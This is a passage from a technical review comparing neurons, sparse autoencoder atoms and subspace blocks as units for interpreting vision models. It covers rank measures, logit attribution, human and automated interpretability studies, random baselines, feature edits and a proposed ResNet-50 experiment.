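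The result also depends on the measure. *Effective rank*, which uses the entropy of the variances, gives more weight to weak directions than stable rank does. It was about 10 for the vanilla and Grassmannian BSFs, in blocks of 16. The same block can have a low stable rank and a high effective rank. If one direction has a variance of 1 and the other fifteen have 2/15 each, the stable rank is 3 and the effective rank is about 11.5. The three strongest directions hold only 42 percent of that block's variance, so calling it three-dimensional would be misleading.

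Even with an accurate count of directions, we wouldn't know in how many ways a concept varies. If the loops of the InceptionV1 curve block are round, each direction of the first harmonic has about 29 percent of the variance, which gives a stable rank of about 3.4, even though the experiment varied only the angle of the curve. Fel, Kowal and Byun suggest that concepts have few dimensions because images are projections of a three-dimensional world, but bent one-dimensional concepts could produce similar numbers.

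A block that is too large can also use more dimensions than its concept has. Dalili and Mahdavi trained blocks of ten directions on synthetic features with one to eight dimensions. Blocks matched to one-dimensional features used 7.1 dimensions on average, counting the directions needed to reach 90 percent of a block's strength. Penalizing unnecessary directions reduced this to 4.2, still far more than the one they needed. An average stable rank above 1 in DINOv3 could therefore come partly from blocks that are too large for simple concepts. Applying the same measure to random 16-dimensional subspaces of DINOv3's activations would give a useful baseline.

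A large block can also merge concepts that often occur together. One of the six-dimensional blocks in GPT-2 responds to weekdays, months, years and seasons, which might be one concept of time or four related ones. Smaller blocks can split a concept instead. If the loops are round, two directions would hold at most 59 percent of the variance in the InceptionV1 curve block's output, leaving the rest to other blocks. In one GPT-2 comparison with equal numbers of active coordinates, no single block size suited both first letters and families such as weekdays and colours. Reducing blocks from six directions to two roughly halved absorption for first letters but more than doubled it for the families.

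### Flat blocks and curved concepts

A block is flat even if the concept inside it is curved. A two-dimensional block reconstructs the orientation circle perfectly, but its plane also contains the circle's centre, where orientation is undefined, and points far outside the circle. The block does not identify which points in the plane are possible orientations. In an online discussion of *Structuring Sparsity*, one commenter objects that blocks are still a lossy way to describe curved concepts and would prefer to read the exact shapes from the network's weights, but does not explain how.

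The objection matters most when someone wants to move along a concept. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues trained a BSF on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a text-to-image model, and found that the codes within a block form curved clouds. For a pretzel prompt, they set the pretzel block to different values that occur in real activations, which changed how the pretzel was twisted and braided. The BSF found the subspace but did not describe the curved shape inside it. To describe that shape for hats, people and cups of coffee, they fitted a flexible two-dimensional grid to each cloud and generated an image at every grid point. Neighbouring images looked alike, although the axes of the grid had no clear meaning.

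The steering results are example images, without scores or a comparison with SAE atoms or random directions, so it is hard to tell how much the blocks improve control. Dalili and Mahdavi measured a simpler edit in Mistral-7B, a language model. Their prompts contain a sentence that names a month, then repeat the sentence up to the month. Removing an eight-dimensional month block lowered the probability of a month as the next word from 86 to 41 percent, while removing a random eight-dimensional subspace had no effect. A similar comparison on an image classifier would show whether the classifier relies on a block to recognize a class.

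### What a block contributes to a logit

A block's contribution follows the same rule as any other unit's. If w is the weight vector of a class and e is the reconstruction error, then

logit = Σ z_g·(D_gw) + w·e + b₀

where b₀ is the class bias. Each block has a small weight vector, D_gw, with one entry per direction. Its contribution is the dot product of this vector with the block's code, and rotating the block's axes doesn't change it.

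In the running example, with φ = (2, 3, 1) and w = (1, −1, 3), suppose the only active block is the plane of neurons 1 and 2. Its code is (2, 3) and its weight vector is (1, −1), so it contributes −1. The error contributes 3, and the two add up to the logit of 2.

As with MCD's concepts, the length of a block's code is a poor guide to the block's contribution to the logit, because one form of the concept can raise the logit while another lowers it. An SAE could give each form its own atom with a fixed weight, which would make the sign of the contribution easier to read but split the concept into several entries. With a block, a reader would need to see the code's direction as well as its contribution.

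Fel, Jacobs and colleagues don't report contributions to class logits. Their main model, DINOv3, has no class logits, and SDXL doesn't classify images. InceptionV1 does, but they studied its early layers, where computing a contribution would require an attribution method to replace w with a context vector for each image. They tested how well single blocks detect ImageNet classes and trained new linear classifiers on the codes, but these tests measure the information in the blocks, not how an existing classifier uses it.

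Their closest measurement uses linear classifiers trained directly on DINOv3's activations. For each classifier direction, they found the best-aligned block and measured the angle between the direction and its projection onto that block. The squared cosine of this angle is MCD's completeness score η for a single concept, so it also tends to be higher for larger blocks and is not a share of the logit.

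## Tests with people, labelled concepts, random baselines and edits

Once a remainder is included, the contributions of neurons, of atoms or of subspaces can each add up to the same logit, so choosing between them requires other evidence. Researchers have shown units to people, matched them with labelled concepts, compared them with random ones and edited them to see what changes.

### A matching task with 481 participants

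*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026) compares neurons with dictionary atoms in an online study of 481 people. It counts a unit as interpretable if people can recognize the pattern in the images that most activate it and find the same pattern in a new image.

In each trial, a participant saw nine images on the right that strongly activate a unit, nine on the left that barely activate it, and two new images in the middle. The task was to pick the new image that matched those on the right. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. Each participant completed 40 trials, each with a different unit, and the units were either all neurons or all atoms. After practice trials and attention checks, 392 people remained across three experiments.

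The first two experiments used 80 neurons from 43 layers of a ResNet-50, and the third used 80 neurons from 11 layers of VGG16. Each neuron had a matching atom:

1. Take the 300 images that most activate the neuron.
2. Learn ten atoms from the layer's activations on these images, using CRAFT's non-negative matrix factorization.
3. Keep the atom that is most often the strongest of the ten.
4. Rank a pool of 2,900 images by this atom's code and choose the trial images from the ranking.

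Colin and colleagues considered choosing the atom at random, but that could have picked up noise. Choosing the most important atom would have favoured atoms over neurons, which were not selected by importance.

The first experiment had a flaw that earlier studies share. If the left-hand panel is full of monkeys and the right-hand one has none, a participant can reject the new image with a monkey in it without ever finding the pattern. In the other two experiments, the left-hand images therefore came from the same ImageNet classes as the right-hand ones, or from related classes if there was no exact match. These are the average accuracies, with 95 percent confidence intervals of about 1.5 points either way:

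| Experiment | Network | Classes matched | Neurons | Atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet-50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet-50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Atoms did significantly better in all three experiments. If we assume that participants guessed with even odds whenever they didn't see the pattern, they saw it in 70 percent of the atom trials in Experiment II and 52 percent of the neuron trials. Atoms are clearly easier to read, but many neurons are readable too.

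Matching the classes widened the gap in ResNet-50 from 4.7 to 8.9 points, so the shortcut had probably helped neurons more than atoms. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and found that the control had only partly worked.

Accuracy for atoms rose with layer depth, with correlations of 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of atoms grows with depth. This is plausible, but they tested only whether each correlation differed from zero, not whether the correlations for atoms and neurons differed from each other. With about 80 units of each kind, the gap between 0.38 and 0.24 could easily be due to chance.

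### What the matched pairs can and cannot show

People might easily recognize a unit that the network hardly uses. Colin and colleagues therefore measured each unit's importance by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the logit, over the 300 images that activate it most. In ResNet-50, atoms and their matching neurons did not differ significantly in importance. In VGG16, the atoms were slightly more important, by 0.002 on average. The standard deviation of the difference was 0.005, so the neuron probably mattered more in many pairs.

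This makes it unlikely that the atoms did better because they looked appealing but were irrelevant. It does not measure how much of a logit a list of atoms would explain, because each comparison uses one atom out of ten and leaves out the reconstruction error.

The matching procedure also gives atoms an advantage, because each atom summarizes the most common pattern in a set of images that already activate the same neuron. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether neurons mix patterns that a dictionary can separate, but a weaker test of the atoms in a dictionary for the whole layer. Colin and colleagues leave testing those atoms to future work. FaCT's smaller user study drew atoms at random from a shared dictionary, and its results also favoured atoms over channels.

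The study also measured how widely the atoms are spread over neurons, using the Hoyer index, which is 1 when an atom involves a single neuron. The average was 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer with 256 neurons, an atom spread evenly over 100 of them would have an index of 0.40, and one spread evenly over 86 would have 0.45. So in both networks, the patterns that people recognize most easily tend to involve many neurons.

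In the preprint, Colin and colleagues interpret the lower value as a sign that ResNet-50 has more superposition. In the abstract on their institute's website, they say only that it is consistent with more distributed and potentially more superposed representations. The weaker wording is better because rotating perpendicular directions would also lower the index. The index also needs a baseline, since random directions score about 0.2.

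ResNet-50 and VGG16 looked about equally interpretable when the units were neurons, but ResNet-50 was ahead by 3.6 points when the units were atoms. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* (2026) reports that a version of DINOv2 trained to agree with human similarity judgments had more interpretable features than ordinary DINOv2 or DINOv3. Because both the choice of unit and the training affect interpretability, a score for atoms in one model cannot be compared directly with a score for neurons in another.

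### Matching atoms to labelled attributes

Experiments with people are slow, so *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses images that people have already labelled. CUB contains bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as breast pattern or bill shape. COCO contains everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs on the class tokens that CLIP and DINOv2 produce for these images. The dictionaries had between 128 and 4,096 atoms, and in most variants about 32 were active per image.

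An atom counts as on if its code is above zero. Its agreement with an attribute is the F1 score, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of images with the attribute for which the atom is on, FP the number without the attribute for which it is on, and FN the number with the attribute for which it is off. Suppose 100 images show a striped belly. An atom that is on for 50 of them and no other images has an F1 score of 0.67. If a second atom is on for 40 of the other striped bellies and for 10 plain ones, the two together score 0.90.

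Because an attribute can be split like this, Klotz and colleagues build small groups of atoms. They pick the atom that best matches the attribute, set aside the images it covers, and repeat with the remaining images. They stop when the F1 score no longer rises or the group reaches its maximum size, usually three. A group counts as on if any of its atoms is on.

A large dictionary will contain some good matches by luck. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

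An atom can also match a concept such as "striped belly" indirectly, for instance by responding to a species that usually has one. To test for this, they used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. If a solid breast becomes spotted, the atoms for "spotted" should turn on and those for "solid" should turn off. Suppose the "spotted" atoms go from being on in 20 percent of the pictures to 60 percent, and the "solid" atoms from 70 to 40 percent. The edit score, which they call TAPAScore, is then 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. They kept 2,933 pairs of birds, and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which an object disappears. In a blind recheck, people rejected about one in ten of the bird pairs that the automatic filter had passed.

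Both scores dropped clearly when untrained SAEs or random activations replaced the trained SAEs, and the edit score fell almost to zero. Two common alternatives were worse at distinguishing trained SAEs from these baselines. The monosemanticity score, which measures the similarity of the images that activate an atom, barely changed, and a score for how well the SAE preserves neighbourhoods in the original activations was higher without training.

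Groups of atoms matched attributes better than single atoms did. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 atoms per group in one top-k dictionary, the groups for half of the bird attributes had at most five atoms, and very few had more than ten. So an attribute spread over many neurons can still be spread over several atoms.

Larger dictionaries were not always better. On CUB, the corrected matching score peaked at 512 atoms for BatchTopK and at 256 for SAEs with nested dictionaries, both below the number of coordinates in a CLIP class token. With top-k SAEs, the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 atoms, but the edit score peaked early and then fell sharply. Many of the additional matches in these dictionaries evidently tracked something that accompanies the attribute rather than the attribute itself. On COCO, the edit score also tended to fall in the largest dictionaries, while the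 matching score did not.

Part of the reason may be that CUB has only about 6,000 training images. With 32 active atoms per image, each atom in a dictionary of 4,096 is active on 47 images on average, compared with 1,500 in a dictionary of 128. An atom active on so few images could easily come to represent only one species or pose.

Klotz and colleagues also trained linear probes, which predict each attribute from a weighted sum of all the neurons. All the SAEs scored well below these probes, so the class token contains information about the attributes that the atoms do not isolate. They did not compare the SAEs with single neurons. That comparison would need a different rule for "on" because a neuron's value in the class token can be positive or negative in any image.

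### Letting a language model name the atoms

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, replace the fixed list of attributes with written explanations. They adapted the autointerpretability score, a method from research on language models, as follows:

1. Divide each image into a grid of 4 by 4 cells and have a vision-language model describe every cell.
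2. Show a language model these descriptions for five images that strongly activate an atom, along with the atom's activation in each cell, and ask it to name the concept.
3. Give it descriptions of ten more images, five strongly activating and five random, and ask it to predict the activations from the name.
4. Correlate the predictions with the real activations.

Three types of SAE were tested on patch activations from three vision transformers, using CUB, Caltech-101 and 100 classes of ImageNet. The SAEs explained between 89 and 99 percent of the variance, but the average autointerpretability score ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. Shuffling the descriptions lowered the score in one setting from 0.35 to about zero, so the descriptions do matter.

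A score can still be low because the atom is hard to interpret, the description of a cell omits what the atom responds to, or the language model guesses badly. Chiaburu and colleagues checked the method against people in a survey with 16 participants, two atoms and 14 usable images. Scores from the model and from people correlated at 0.62, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for scores computed on thousands of atoms.

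The main conclusion of Chiaburu and colleagues is that the usual metrics for SAEs mostly do not agree with one another or with the autointerpretability score, so no single metric is enough. Klotz and colleagues recommend the matching score and the edit score, which distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because both found the monosemanticity score unreliable, and Chiaburu and colleagues did not test the two scores that Klotz and colleagues recommend. Both scores are also anchored in ground truth, which Chiaburu and colleagues argue evaluations should be.

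The dictionaries also differed in sparsity. In the ReLU SAEs that Chiaburu and colleagues trained, about half of all atoms were active on a typical patch, and in the top-k SAEs about a fifth, so both types were hardly sparse. In the third type, which picks atoms one at a time, only 0.8 percent were active, and it scored highest in most settings. The weak correlations between metrics come from 27 combinations of SAE, transformer and dataset, nine for each type of SAE, so they partly reflect differences between the three training methods.

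Some atoms would score well under one approach and badly under the other, even if both used identical dictionaries. An atom that responds to a particular curve of the bill could match a CUB attribute well but score badly if the descriptions mention only "a pointed grey shape". An atom that responds to wet leaves could be easy to describe but match none of the bird attributes. Neither group applied its score to the neurons of the same layer in its main experiments, so these results do not show whether atoms are better than neurons.

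### Do trained dictionaries beat random ones?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) started with synthetic data, so they knew which directions an SAE should find. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 atoms and about 20 active per vector, matching how the data was made.

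When all features were equally common, top-k SAEs recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, counting a feature as recovered if its cosine with an atom was above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, top-k SAEs recovered 43 percent and the three other types recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of which were among the most frequent. All four types explained about 71 percent of the variance.

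A dictionary can explain a lot with the wrong atoms because it has so many to choose from. Among 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, the closest to a given vector typically has a cosine of about a third with it. That atom accounts for about a ninth of the vector's squared length, and twenty well-chosen atoms can account for most of it.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on activations from two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, keeping part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. One baseline kept the atoms fixed and trained only the encoder. Another kept the encoder's directions fixed and trained the atoms. In the third, called soft-frozen, the atoms could move, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These baselines came close to fully trained SAEs in automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), in predicting labelled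 concepts from a few atoms (0.69 against 0.72) and in targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72).

The result is a serious warning about the metrics, but the soft-frozen baseline is only partly random. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 neurons per layer, and in so many dimensions a random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any feature, so these atoms can learn a good deal about the features. Fixing the atoms completely is a cleaner test of whether their directions matter, although the encoder still learns when to use each one.

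The synthetic experiment uses neither images nor text, so it applies to vision as much as to language. It gives good reason to distrust explained variance as evidence that an SAE has found a classifier's features. We can't assume, however, that the frozen baselines would give the same results on image activations. In the closest equivalent in vision, the check by Klotz and colleagues, trained SAEs did clearly better than completely untrained ones, but those are much easier to beat than SAEs with random atoms and a trained encoder. Running the matching and edit scores on frozen baselines for CLIP or DINOv2 would show how far the frozen-baseline results hold for vision.

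Random baselines have also been informative for neurons, in the rotation experiment on AlexNet, and for subspaces, in DRSA's patch-removal test.

### Turning a feature up and looking at the picture

The images that activate an atom most strongly often share several properties, so it is unclear which one the atom responds to. If they all show birds with pale tails in flight, it might respond to the colour, the posture or the flying. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) change the atom's strength and turn the result back into an image.

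Their method, RecSAEI, uses SAEs trained on patch activations from DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. To multiply an atom's code z by γ, it changes the patch's activation vector h to

h′ = h + (γ − 1)z·d

where d is the atom's direction. This leaves everything else in h as it was, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The edit applies only to the patches where the atom is most active. A separately trained decoder then produces an image from the edited patches. For the atom with the pale tails, increasing the code made the tail feathers whiter, which points to colour.

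To test whether such pictures help, Gu and colleagues selected 1,000 atoms for each setting and five pairs of new images per atom. The images in a pair had similar activations overall but very different codes for the atom. GPT-5.6-Terra, a multimodal language model, had to say which image activated the atom more, using different kinds of evidence. Guessing would give 50 percent. These are the results with DINOv3:

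| Evidence | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top images and edits | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and weakly activating images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Adding weakly activating images helped far more than adding edits. This fits Hesse and colleagues' finding that top images alone can hide what suppresses a neuron. Edits added another 1 to 2 points on birds and cars but lowered accuracy on ImageNet. With SigLIP 2, edits helped on all four datasets when the evaluator also had both strongly and weakly activating real images. The gain from edits is small but fairly consistent. The evaluator was a language model, so the effect on people's understanding is unknown.

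The edited pictures also depend on the decoder, which may add details that usually accompany a change. Gu and colleagues checked whether edits changed the target atom in the intended direction, and for patch atoms only 64.4 percent did. A picture can therefore give a useful hint about an atom's meaning without reliably showing what the edit did.

The decoder takes only patches, so an atom of the class token can't be edited directly. Instead, RecSAEI finds the patch atoms that most affect it and edits them together. This moved the class-token atom in the intended direction 87.0 percent of the time. Editing patch atoms affected the target more selectively than moving the patches directly along the gradient only when at least 32 atoms were edited. In one example, the picture kept changing noticeably until about 128 were edited. An image-level feature that looks like one unit in the class token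 can therefore depend on dozens of units in the patches. In that analysis, one of the strongest contributors was an "Elsewhere" atom of the kind that Fel, Wang and colleagues found in DINOv2.

Gu and colleagues did not edit neurons or subspaces in the same way, and they measured how atoms responded, not how class logits changed. Their experiments support using edits to interpret atoms but do not show that atoms are the best units to edit.

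### Why the scores are hard to compare

A search through more units will find better matches by luck. If each unit has a 1 percent chance of matching an attribute by luck, a search through ten units has a 10 percent chance of finding at least one match, and a search through a hundred has a 63 percent chance. The size of the layer limits the number of neurons, but a dictionary can be any size. Subtracting the score of an equally large random dictionary corrects for this, as long as the random dictionary is a fair comparison.

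Comparing methods by number of units also ignores how many coordinates each unit contains. This affects the comparisons of MCD's subspaces with single directions, because a subspace can have several coordinates and a direction has only one. A fair comparison should therefore report results for equal numbers of units, which matter to a reader, and for equal numbers of coordinates, which affect how much of the activation vector the units can capture.

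Reconstruction error can distort the measured effect of an edit. In the running example, the dictionary with codes of 2 and 0.8 rebuilds φ with a logit of 1.6 instead of 2. Deleting the second atom from the reconstruction gives a logit of 0. Comparing this with the original logit attributes 2 points to the atom, but it contributes only 1.6, and the other 0.4 come from the missing error. Adding the error back, as RecSAEI does, avoids the problem. Neurons have no reconstruction error, so the mistake affects only atoms and blocks. It overstates their effect when the missing error would have raised the logit, as in this example, and understates it when the error would have lowered the logit.

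Choosing a unit after seeing the results creates a different bias. If researchers pick the atom that best matches "striped belly" and report its score on the same images, some of that score is luck. Fong and Vedaldi avoided this by testing channels on separate images, and Gu and colleagues did the same with atoms. The bias grows with each additional choice, such as the layer, the dictionary size or the most convincing pictures.

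Edits can also produce activations that no real image would. When Gu and colleagues moved patches along the gradient beyond a small step, the pictures collapsed and the target atom's response became weaker. A network's output on such activations is weak evidence of how it classifies photographs. Removing a subspace with 44 dimensions usually moves φ much further than removing one atom, so it may lower accuracy more just because the edit is larger. A random edit of the same length at the same positions is a better control than deleting a random atom, which is usually inactive. Replacing a unit's value with its value in another real image is less disruptive than setting it to zero, although the resulting combination of values may still be unusual.

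A task's design can favour one kind of unit. In the experiment by Colin and colleagues, the top images for a two-dimensional orientation block would show curves at every angle. People might see "curves" at once, or they might see no pattern, and the block would then score lower for being more general than an atom.

### Testing all three on one layer

No published study appears to compare neurons, sparse dictionary atoms and multi-dimensional subspaces on the same model and layer using tests with people, labelled concepts and edits. Most studies cover two of the three units. Colin and colleagues tested neurons and atoms, and Dey and colleagues tested neurons and principal components. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues compared channels with subspaces but did not test a sparse dictionary. MCD's deletion test compared subspaces with single directions, and CODEC's experiments on controlling a classifier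 compared two dictionaries. The networks, layers and measures differ, so these results do not support a ranking of the three units.

A suitable place for a direct test would be the end of the third of ResNet-50's four stages. It has 1,024 channels that follow a ReLU, which gives neurons a reasonable chance, and the layers after it are nonlinear, so deletions can reveal something that the contributions do not already imply. The comparison could look like this:

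| Kind of unit | Number of units | Active at each position | Random counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,024 | The 32 largest | Randomly rotated axes |
| Atoms | 8,192 | 32 | Fixed random atoms, trained encoder |
| Blocks of four directions | 2,048 | 8 | Fixed random blocks, trained encoder |

All three would use 32 coordinates per position, and the two dictionaries would have the same number of directions. One set of images would train the dictionaries, a second would select and label units, and a third would provide the results. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show which differences are stable.

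The test with people could use the matching task with matched classes. Colin and colleagues planned for a minimum of about 60 participants per condition. At that number, the six conditions (three kinds of unit and their random counterparts) would need about 360 people. For blocks, half of the trials could show images with similar codes and half could show images from the block's full range, to separate one form of a concept from the whole concept.

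The researchers would use labelled attributes to test the same units without people. For each class, they would then choose a short list of units using the second set of images and measure how much of the logit those units account for on the third set, reporting the reconstruction error separately. When deleting units, they would leave that error in place and use random edits of equal length as controls. They would also use pairs of images that differ in one attribute, which can show whether the right units respond without causing unusual activations inside the network.

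The results could distinguish between explanations that current studies cannot tell apart. If blocks beat atoms when each method gets eight units but not when each gets 32 coordinates, their advantage comes from grouping directions, not from finding better ones. If random atoms with a trained encoder beat neurons by as much as trained atoms do, the benefit comes from having a larger set to choose from. If people recognize trained atoms more easily than neurons but removing neurons has a larger effect, the units that are easiest to recognize are not the ones that best explain the classifier's decision.
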